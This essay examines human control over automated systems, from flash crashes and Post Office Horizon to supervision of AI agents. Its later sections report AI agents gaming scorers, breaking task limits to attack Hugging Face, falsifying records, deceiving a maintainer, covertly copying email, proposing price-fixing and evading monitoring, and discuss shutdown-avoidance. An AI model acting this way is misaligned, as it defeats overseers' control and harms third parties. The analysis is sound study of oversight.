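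| | Southern keeps dispatchers | Southern buys software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Northern keeps dispatchers | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| Northern buys software | 12, 4 | 8, 8 |

If Southern keeps its dispatchers, Northern earns 12 by buying the software and 10 by refusing. If Southern buys, Northern earns 8 by buying and 4 by refusing. Northern earns more by buying in either case, and so does Southern. Both therefore buy and earn 8 each, although both would have preferred the 10 they started with. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

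A promise alone does not help, because a company that expects the other to keep its word can still gain £2 million by breaking its own. Suppose instead that the companies make a binding agreement under which any company that uses the software must pay a fine of £5 million a year. A company that buys alone then earns £7 million instead of £12 million, and if both buy, each earns £3 million instead of £8 million. Each company now does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and earn £10 million each.

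A fine below £2 million changes nothing, while one above £4 million makes refusal the better choice in every case. Between those figures, each company will refuse only if it expects the other to refuse as well, so the agreement could hold for years and then collapse after a rumour.

Companies that deal with each other year after year sometimes don't need a fine to deter cheating. If each knows that the other will buy the software as soon as it does, a company that cheats gains an extra 2 for one year and loses 2 in every later year. That deters a company that cares enough about the future, but not one that expects to bankrupt its rival before the rival can respond.

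The preferences of customers and drivers count as well as those of the owners. Customers may gain from lower prices when both companies buy the software, and an agreement between the companies not to buy it could be an illegal cartel. The drivers might want the agreement more than anyone. This is a reason to leave such rules to a legislature, which can hear from all three groups. The table assumes that one company's gain is largely the other's loss, which isn't always true. A village bakery that kneads by hand for customers who like its bread can ignore a factory's mixers as long as those customers keep coming.

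Almost the whole world has abandoned one technology, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), under a binding agreement. Manufacturers used these gases in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam until scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to common cuts and restricted their trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country could not easily profit by refusing to join. Later amendments turned the cuts into a ban and created a fund to help poorer countries comply. Companies could also develop substitutes at a tolerable cost. Cheating was still possible, but it could be detected from abroad. In 2018 researchers reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC, and they later traced much of it to eastern China with instruments across the sea. The emissions then fell.

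### Government by competition

If Dafoe is right, people in highly competitive settings have less control than their formal choices suggest. Northern's owner can aim to run a profitable company with human dispatchers, but cannot reliably achieve that goal. As with the mill owner whose competitors kept him from slowing the engine, no machine has gained the control that Northern's owner lacks. Southern has not gained it either, since it is in the same position. Neither company controls the outcome, because it depends on how their two decisions combine.

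Competition is hard to describe as rule by machines, because it spreads whatever gives an advantage, and much of that is not machinery. Gilbreth's way of laying bricks was mostly a new set of movements, and conscription spread among European states after France had raised mass armies with it. Where labour is cheap enough, competition can even favour people over machines, as Heilbroner's remark about slavery suggests.

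The difference affects what people can do about it. If the software ruled Northern, switching it off would free the company, but in the table a company that switches off its software while its rival keeps its own running drops from 8 to 4. The companies need a rule that covers both of them, and within one country a legislature can make one, as Congress did for boilers.

States have no legislature above them, so the autonomous technology thesis is most plausible for weapons and anything else that decides wars. The Montreal Protocol shows that states can sometimes bind each other, but no country's survival depended on the chemicals it restricted. If being the only buyer of the software earned Northern £30 million instead of £12 million, the fine would have to exceed £20 million to keep it from breaking the agreement. A government that thinks the outcome of a war depends on breaking a treaty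 may not be deterred by any penalty the other members could impose.

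## Who is in control when machines decide and people only supervise?

Competition rewards speed as well as low cost, and waiting for a person to approve each decision slows a company down. In financial markets, programs buy and sell faster than anyone can read the price. A person can influence such a program only before it starts or after it has finished.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), spent months reconstructing what happened. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the summary of their findings.

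News of the European debt crisis had already made traders nervous. Standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the prices of 500 large American companies, had shrunk by 55% since early morning. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further falls. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

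Such a rule works well if heavy trading means many people want to buy. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. But if other programs pass the same contracts back and forth, so that the volume rises to 50,000, the program sells 4,500, although no new buyer has arrived.

Something like this happened. The first contracts the fund sold probably went to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. Between 2:41 and 2:44 these traders sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. Trading volume rose, the fund's program sold faster, and the price fell by about 3% in four minutes. Then, in 14 seconds, the high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and ended up with only about 200 more than before. The price dropped another 1.7%.

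At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Some sellers withdrew and some buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose.

There was a separate crisis in individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sudden fall so that people could assess it before trading resumed. The pauses worked as intended, but the people who took over did not know whether the prices were real or a data error, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many stopped trading. Others traded by hand but could follow only a few of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. With so few firms still trading, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

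Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. That evening the exchanges and the industry's self-regulatory body cancelled every trade made at a price 60% or more away from the security's 2:40 price, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities.

The fund's program was not the only cause. It had sold about 35,000 contracts when the price reached its lowest point, and it sold the other 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, while the price was rising. It followed the same rule in the crash and the recovery, and the difference was how many others were willing to buy. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit". American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with placing huge sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on that day. He pleaded guilty in 2016,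 though economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

People had a great deal of control before the crash. For an earlier sale, the same fund company had combined manual trading with programs that accounted for price and time, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time it chose a cruder rule, and the sale took 20 minutes. Engineers at the exchange had also decided in advance when trading should halt.

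During the fall, each firm could still switch off its own programs, but for a few minutes no person or program could control the market price. The fund's staff presumably could have stopped their sale at any time in those 20 minutes, but did not. The fall in the E-Mini ended when a machine carried out a decision people had made earlier. Afterwards people regained control. They cancelled trades, and regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any large company's share that moved by 10% within five minutes.

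### Programs that learn to keep prices high

A crash is obvious to everyone, but a supervisor may see a pricing program's results every day and have no reason to question them.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. Two firms sell similar products, and each program picks one of 15 prices in every period. It remembers the two prices from the period before, which can form 225 combinations. For each combination it keeps 15 scores, one for each price it could charge next, or 3,375 scores in all. A score is an estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price. After each period, the program updates the score of the price it has just charged:

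new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit just earned + δ × best score in the new situation)

In the main experiment, the speed of learning α was 0.15 and the weight given to the future δ was 0.95. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the price with the best score. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could not exchange messages.

The pricing programs learned to charge more than competing firms normally would. On a scale where 0% is the profit of ordinary competition and 100% is the profit of a monopoly, profits reached 85% with two programs competing, 64% with three and 56% with four.

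High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. Its rival responded by cutting its price too, and both then returned to the old level, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the firm that cut its price first made less profit than if it had kept its price high. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, which made such retaliation impossible, most of the extra profit disappeared. The extra profit also shrank to 16% when they lowered δ, the weight given to future profits, to 0.35, so that future losses hardly counted.

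The main doubt is about how long the programs take to settle down. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 periods. That would take eight years for a shop that changed its prices every five minutes, and over 2,300 years for one that changed them daily. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge this but add that prices start to rise much earlier. The economists Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin have argued that such results can have little to do with sophisticated cooperation and come instead from programs that stop experimenting too soon. If they are right, customers would still pay the same high price, but the problem would be easier to fix.

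Petrol stations provide some evidence that this happens outside simulations. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied stations in Germany, where they must report every price change to the authorities and pricing software became widely available in 2017. In the 2020 version of the study, stations that adopted the software raised their margins by an average of 9%, but only if they had a competitor nearby. Where there were two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, and rose by 28% if both did. The rise began about a year after adoption.

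A station with no local competitor gained nothing, which suggests that the gains elsewhere did not come simply from better estimates of what drivers would pay. But the researchers could not observe which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and quicker responses to rivals, and may have misclassified some stations. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay have also shown that software can raise prices without anything like collusion, because rivals have little reason to cut prices when they know a firm will match every cut within minutes.

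Language models can keep prices high without years of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 into a market much like Calvano's. The agents reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred periods. Small changes in the instructions, none of which mentioned cooperating, greatly affected how high prices went. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they were avoiding price wars. In a simulated contest that Andon Labs reported in February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went further and emailed rival agents to propose fixing prices. A competition authority would recognise that as an ordinary cartel, but it has no agreement to prosecute when programs only watch each other's prices.

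The owner kept control of the program in each of these cases. A station owner who checked the prices every morning would see good margins and approve the prices. Supervision protects the supervisor's aims, so drivers who want cheap petrol need someone to supervise prices on their behalf.

### Why watching a machine is hard

Even when the supervisor and the public want the same thing, a person may be badly suited to supervising machines. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about people who monitor industrial processes and aircraft.

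Designers automate a job because they consider people slow and unreliable, and then ask a person to check that the machine does it properly. But people are poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cites evidence that when people monitor something that hardly changes, their attention declines within about half an hour. Designers also leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest part of the job. And an operator who takes over only when something has gone wrong needs more skill than usual but has had less practice.

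The crash of Air France flight 447 shows how quickly this can matter. In June 2009, over the Atlantic, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little training in flying by hand at high altitude, pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift and did not recognise what was happening. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people aboard died.

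Bainbridge's argument also implies that when a computer makes decisions by weighing more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can follow its reasoning as it happens. The supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This works for a chemical plant whose temperature should stay within known limits, but much less well for a decision to refuse a loan, because a wrong refusal looks the same as a right one.

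People who supervise machines tend to accept the machine's output, a habit psychologists call automation bias. They may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow its advice despite other evidence. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this second error in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced classified about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

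Experience helped, but the experts still did far worse when the machine misled them. Although the study was small and its setting artificial, it gives reason to doubt that adding an expert to a system removes most of its errors, particularly those that look plausible.

### When is human control meaningful?

A person can be present and contribute nothing, so the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) tried to define meaningful human control without relying on anyone's presence. Writing mainly about autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, they set two conditions.

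The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. A lift door that reopens when it touches a passenger's arm meets this condition even with nobody watching, because people want doors that don't injure anyone. The fund's selling program in 2010 did not meet it, because the program sold without regard to price, which the fund had reason to care about.

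The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. Suppose a council officer signs 300 refusals of housing benefit a day, each recommended by a program. The officer doesn't know how the program errs, the manager assumes that the officer checks, and the supplier says that the council makes the decisions. The condition is not met, even though a person approves every refusal. It would be met if an engineer who knew the program's faults had to answer for its mistakes.

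The usefulness of the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count. The petrol stations' software responds very well to the owners' reasons and hardly at all to the customers'. The tracing condition can also fail long before anyone notices, as it did at the British Post Office.

### The Post Office and its computer

From 1999 the Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system built by the company that became Fujitsu's British subsidiary. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of these branches, and the Post Office held them liable for missing money. Horizon sometimes reported shortfalls that did not exist. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, it recorded one £8,000 cash delivery four times, which made the branch look £24,000 short. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, watched a shortfall double on her screen as she followed the Post Office helpline's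 instructions.

Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases involving Horizon. The Post Office brought about 700 of the prosecutions itself. Some of those convicted went to prison, and many others lost their savings or their homes. Hamilton pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office dropped a charge of theft.

English law made it harder for sub-postmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished this requirement, partly because it had become a nuisance in routine cases. Courts went back to presuming that a computer works unless there is evidence that it doesn't. A sub-postmaster therefore had to produce evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs.

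In 2019, in a case brought by 555 sub-postmasters led by Alan Bates, the High Court found that errors in the Post Office's Horizon accounting system could cause false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021. Most of the others stood until a television drama caused a public outcry in January 2024. That May, Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland with a single Act, and Scotland passed its own. The Acts left in place the legal presumption that computers work correctly, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change it.

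People at every stage could have acted differently, so this was not rule by a computer. Automation bias doesn't fully explain it either. The public inquiry found in 2025 that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could be wrong, and the organisation had money and a reputation to protect. The case shows how an institution can use a machine's output to overrule the people best placed to see the fault. Sub-postmasters could see that the figures made no sense but had no power to stop the process, and the prosecutors, who did have that power, did not look into the figures properly.

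### Approving an agent's actions

AI agents put ordinary office workers in the position of Bainbridge's operators. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally required its user's permission before running a command that could change something. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for this permission.

That figure alone doesn't show that they are careless. If 97% of the commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 97%. To find out whether users would notice a harmful one, the company paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent, and the testers believed they were in a coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about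 5% did after 50 or more requests.

An automated check, itself an AI system, blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and let through 6 that they had refused. In August 2026, Anthropic made this check the default for many of its users, instead of asking them about each step.

The company was justifying a change to its own product, and the testers were working in an environment that wasn't their own, where they lost nothing if a file was deleted. People probably take more care with their own work. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within a session, since the stakes were the same throughout. Willison accepts that constant requests for approval don't make people safe, but points out that the automated check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or file for the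 agent to read.

Users also give up step-by-step approval as they gain experience. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of the study, describes this as trust building gradually, but notes that some users may just be changing a default they never liked. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble, which could make their supervision better or worse, depending on how well they watch.

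When Claude Code presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single commands. Before work begins, users can check a plan against what they wanted, whereas a command in the middle of a task may make sense only to someone who has followed the earlier ones.

### Reviewing an agent's code

Programmers can also catch mistakes after the agent has finished. In most companies, a colleague must review and approve a proposed change to the code, called a pull request, before it is merged into the shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks one software company whose technical chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

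Output per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers attribute only part of this rise, a factor of about 1.46, to AI. They compared developers before and after they adopted the tools, and with colleagues in the same month. The estimate assumes that developers did not change their habits for other reasons. By the end of the period, AI tools were writing about 90% of the pull requests.

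The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and so did the share that reversed an earlier change. Review changed far more. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

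These percentages hide large changes in the absolute numbers, because the company was producing 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 at the start. People commented on about 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the later 310, so they were writing more substantive reviews than before. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

The steady merge rate is weak evidence about whether this matters, because reviewers who become more lenient merge bad changes along with good ones, which keeps the rate high. The low rate of reversals is better evidence, because a large increase in broken code would have forced people to undo more of it. He et al. take it as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, people reverse a change only when somebody notices a fault and traces it to that change. A security hole that nobody exploits for two years,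 or working code that no employee understands, would not show up in the reversal rate.

The steady merge and reversal rates over ten months therefore fit two explanations. The AI reviewers may be catching what people used to catch, in which case the company has lost very little, or faults may be accumulating where nobody looks. The company could tell which by putting known faults into some pull requests and counting how many get through, much as Anthropic did with its testers.

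Studies of other projects give mixed evidence on how closely people review code written with AI. In a sample of open-source software, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that people merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones, but that those from four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, the share reviewed by a person was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes than for others. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific users probably account for much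 of it. Comments per thousand lines of code fell for every type of change, including those without AI. Reviewers may be paying less attention to all changes because there are more of them. That would also fit the finding at He's company that AI-written changes were no less likely than others to get a human review, after accounting for author and month.

### What a supervisor needs

One of the best-known cases of a person overruling a machine took place on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

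Petrov had only minutes to decide, but he had evidence beyond the alarm. Ground radar showed no missiles, and he thought a real attack would begin with far more than five. He was an engineer who knew the system well and knew it was new and unreliable. His superiors had given him the job of judging whether a warning was real, so he did not need permission to doubt it. A less qualified officer with the same few minutes might have passed the warning on.

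Time is the easiest requirement of human supervision to measure. A person who gets 100 approval requests a day and spends two minutes on each needs more than three hours. If the employer allows half an hour, each request gets 18 seconds. The person then has the authority to refuse but is unlikely to use it well. Laws that give workers a right to human review of a dismissal have the same weakness if the reviewer must decide 50 cases in a morning.

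The supervisor also needs information that does not come from the machine being checked. Petrov had the radar, but a council officer who sees only the program's recommendation and a summary the program wrote has nothing to compare it with. Supervisors must stay competent too. Airports insert false images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and shows their managers how many weapons they miss. Few offices that rely on AI systems test their reviewers this way.

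People who supervise work need to be able to stop it without being penalised. Assembly workers at Toyota can pull a cord to summon help, and managers expect them to use it. The line stops if the problem isn't fixed in time. A code reviewer whose employer counts merged pull requests can formally stop a change too, but the count gives them a reason not to.

No company could give all this to every decision a fast machine makes. But it can have people set limits beforehand, as the Chicago exchange did, and review only plans and actions that cannot be undone. Someone still has to decide what people review, and a company whose rivals review less will be under pressure to do the same.

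## Do AI agents pursue aims that nobody gave them?

A supervisor who approves a machine's plan assumes that the machine will then pursue the plan's aim. In 1960, Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel argued in the journal *Science* about whether this assumption is safe. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, thought machines could escape the control of the people who built them. Samuel, an engineer at IBM, replied that they could not, because a machine has no will of its own.

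### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacks the popular belief that only what people put into a machine can come out of it. People took this to mean that they could always change what a machine was doing, so they laughed at Butler's prediction. Wiener thought the engines of Butler's day were far less hazardous than the machines of 1960, because the engines supplied only power while the newer machines did some thinking and communicating.

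One of his examples was a program that played checkers. It scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as the value of pieces won and lost. Between games, it went over its record and adjusted the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat Samuel, who had programmed it.

Wiener granted that people might eventually understand everything such a machine does, but perhaps only long after it had finished, when it was too late to correct anything. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot sense the position of his body. Similarly, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could switch it off at any time, but might be bankrupt before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt in time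 had better be sure that they really want "the purpose put into the machine".

Samuel answered that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that it derives from those by rules the programmer specified.

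Wiener and Samuel agree that a machine's purpose comes from people, but they disagree about whether supplying the purpose keeps people in control. Wiener is right that it may not. The bottle factory has no will of its own, yet its owner could not change its goal in time to save his business. Samuel's reply doesn't address this problem, because it only explains where the goal came from. It works better against another of Wiener's arguments, that a machine, like a clever slave, cannot be both fully intelligent and fully obedient. Unlike a slave, who has his own interests before anyone buys him, a checkers program starts with none.

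Samuel and Wiener also disagree about how much the programmer has specified. Samuel wrote the rule his program used to adjust its weights, but he did not choose the weights. Engineers today write the training procedure for an AI system with billions of weights, and nobody writes the rules it follows to get from one intention to the next. Samuel never accepted Wiener's view. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he praised an earlier paper of Wiener's as level-headed and regretted Wiener's later "obsession with the dangers of automation".

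### Three sources of an unintended aim

The simplest source of such aims is a badly specified goal, as in the bottle factory. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for its score. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so the program learned to drive in circles, hitting the same few targets. It outscored human players without finishing the race.

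People can also give an agent conflicting instructions. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had told a model to post its results only on the company's internal chat system, but the instructions for the public benchmark the model was working on were to post results on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions instead of OpenAI's and spent an hour getting past the restrictions in its way.

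A program can also learn the wrong aim in training even when people reward it for the right one. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in 2022 with a video game in which a program earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards in training, so the program could not have learned from the rewards which one people meant.

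Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 that one of its agents had written, but never run, scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The company thinks the cause might be training meant to teach models to resist malicious instructions hidden in text.

The third source is an intermediate aim that an agent adopts because it helps with the task. Money, passwords and computing power help with almost any task, and being switched off hinders almost all of them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often uses the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It cannot do so if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it places no value on its own existence. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" include such aims. He seems to have thought them harmless because the programmer's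 rules would govern them.

The three sources of these aims need different remedies. A better goal fixes the boat race, and more varied training fixes the coin game. Neither would necessarily stop the robot from guarding its off switch. To prevent that, people have to limit the means an agent may use, and the agent has to keep to those limits.

### What agents did in the summer of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It started tens of thousands of agents, gave each its own task, and did not permit them to contact one another. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete as instructed.

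About 1,200 agents then found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. The three report that about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and exposed a limited amount of private data, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

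Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think that an outside process probably ended them. Presumably nobody did this to halt the attack, since OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The agents had also compromised OpenAI's research systems, and on 20 July the company shut down the service on which it trained them.

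The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a cybersecurity test 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to deceive the volunteer in charge of a public software project into accepting harmful code, but the volunteer refused. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security staff noticed it on 28 July, ended every run within an hour, and found no evidence of real harm.

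AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. AISI also does not yet know to what extent the agents believed the situation was fictional.

OpenAI took longest to discover a third incident. In June, its agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for older people, and the company learned of it in August.

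### What the agents were after

Cotra reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that most of the agents joined the attack to find out how an automated scorer worked and how to fool it. The agents could already produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. Cotra had begun the investigation thinking that they had gone to Hugging Face to steal the answers.

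Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, a broader interest in shared infrastructure or passwords in 66, and a desire to help other agents in 21. The investigators did not check these classifications closely, and they found the AI system unreliable in other parts of the work, so there is little reason to trust the exact numbers. But the interest in the scorer also appears in the agents' messages and in the work they assigned to each other.

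Much of this supports Samuel. The agents were trying to pass a test that people had set, and the investigators report no sign that they aimed to rule anyone or to escape for its own sake. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, which would be unlikely if their aim were to survive.

But Samuel's account requires subsidiary intentions to follow the programmer's rules, and these agents knowingly broke them. Their instructions allowed only one way of completing each task. Many wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds, then carried on anyway. They pursued a pass from the scorer instead of the task itself, though nobody had asked them to. Training that rewards high scores is a likely cause, but the investigation did not cover how the agents were trained. All three sources of unintended aims probably played a part. People set impossible tasks, training apparently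 taught the agents to value the score, and attacking another company became a way to get it.

The help that agents gave each other is harder for Samuel to explain. An agent that sacrifices its own task to gather information for others does not get that intention from its task. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain this. If so, people did put the habit of cooperation into the machines, which then used it where nobody wanted it. Samuel could still correctly say that nothing came out that had not been put in, but that would not help anyone predict what a machine will do.

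OpenAI says its agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", while AISI says its agent acted to complete the task it had been set. These descriptions of the two organisations' incidents are compatible, because an agent can try to complete a task in a way that defeats the task's purpose.

Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, takes a more alarming view in *Import AI 471*. He thinks the July agents could "alter their own goals" as a group and that AI systems are much better than people at coordinating. The agents did change their plans fast. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on their message board at the height of the attack soon joined in. But they changed only their method. They were still trying to fool the scorer, and they lost interest in Hugging Face partly because it had revealed nothing useful about the scorer.

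Their coordination was also uneven. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Some accidentally impersonated or overruled each other. Another agent asked the group whether it could email a real researcher for access to data. A second agent vetoed this as improper, and the first obeyed. The agents did accept an authority, but one they had set up themselves. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that alerted anyone.

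The summer's incidents therefore support Samuel's argument about will and Wiener's about control. Wiener's emphasis on speed fits them less well, because the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, long enough for somebody to intervene. OpenAI could have stopped its agents but did not know that it needed to, which is closer to Wiener's example of the patient with ataxia. The agents also made the need to intervene harder to detect. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests, in the hope of deceiving the scorer.

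### Doing the research and directing it

Agents do a large share of the work inside the AI companies and direct a smaller share. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It also says Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The first figure is the company's own count, and for the second Anthropic had its own models rate how far Claude had led the work.

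The two figures cover different kinds of work in different months, so they can't be compared exactly. But if the ratings are roughly right, Claude went from doing under 1% of the leading to about a quarter of it in six months, while the power loom's share of the decisions stayed close to zero throughout the nineteenth century.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents at OpenAI rarely did high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These interventions show that the agents still needed people, but they are weaker evidence that people were in command, because a person who helps a stuck agent may only be helping it continue with an approach it chose.

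Leading a project is also different from choosing its aim. People at Anthropic decided that there would be a next model for Claude to work on. One of the July agents took the lead without anyone's permission. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, which passed parts of the work on to others, but it was directing the work towards passing a test that it had not designed.

### Pausing, restarting and shelving

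After the July breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. This form of training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. OpenAI says the pause did not halt all its research, and that the stronger security that followed brought "great cost and delays". In August, Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests of its models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

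OpenAI paused training again after 20 September, when a configuration error gave a research model limited access to the internet. It restarted training on 1 October, this time without any connection to the live internet, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. In late September the company also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

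People at these companies could still take back what they had delegated, and could bear the losses from doing so. But the second pause lasted only 11 days, and a company with strong competitors has good reason to keep such pauses short. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop development when it cannot make a system safe enough, but OpenAI itself decides when that is the case, and outsiders can check only to a limited extent. METR and Redwood reported in October that they had found a weakness in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed this and the other weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

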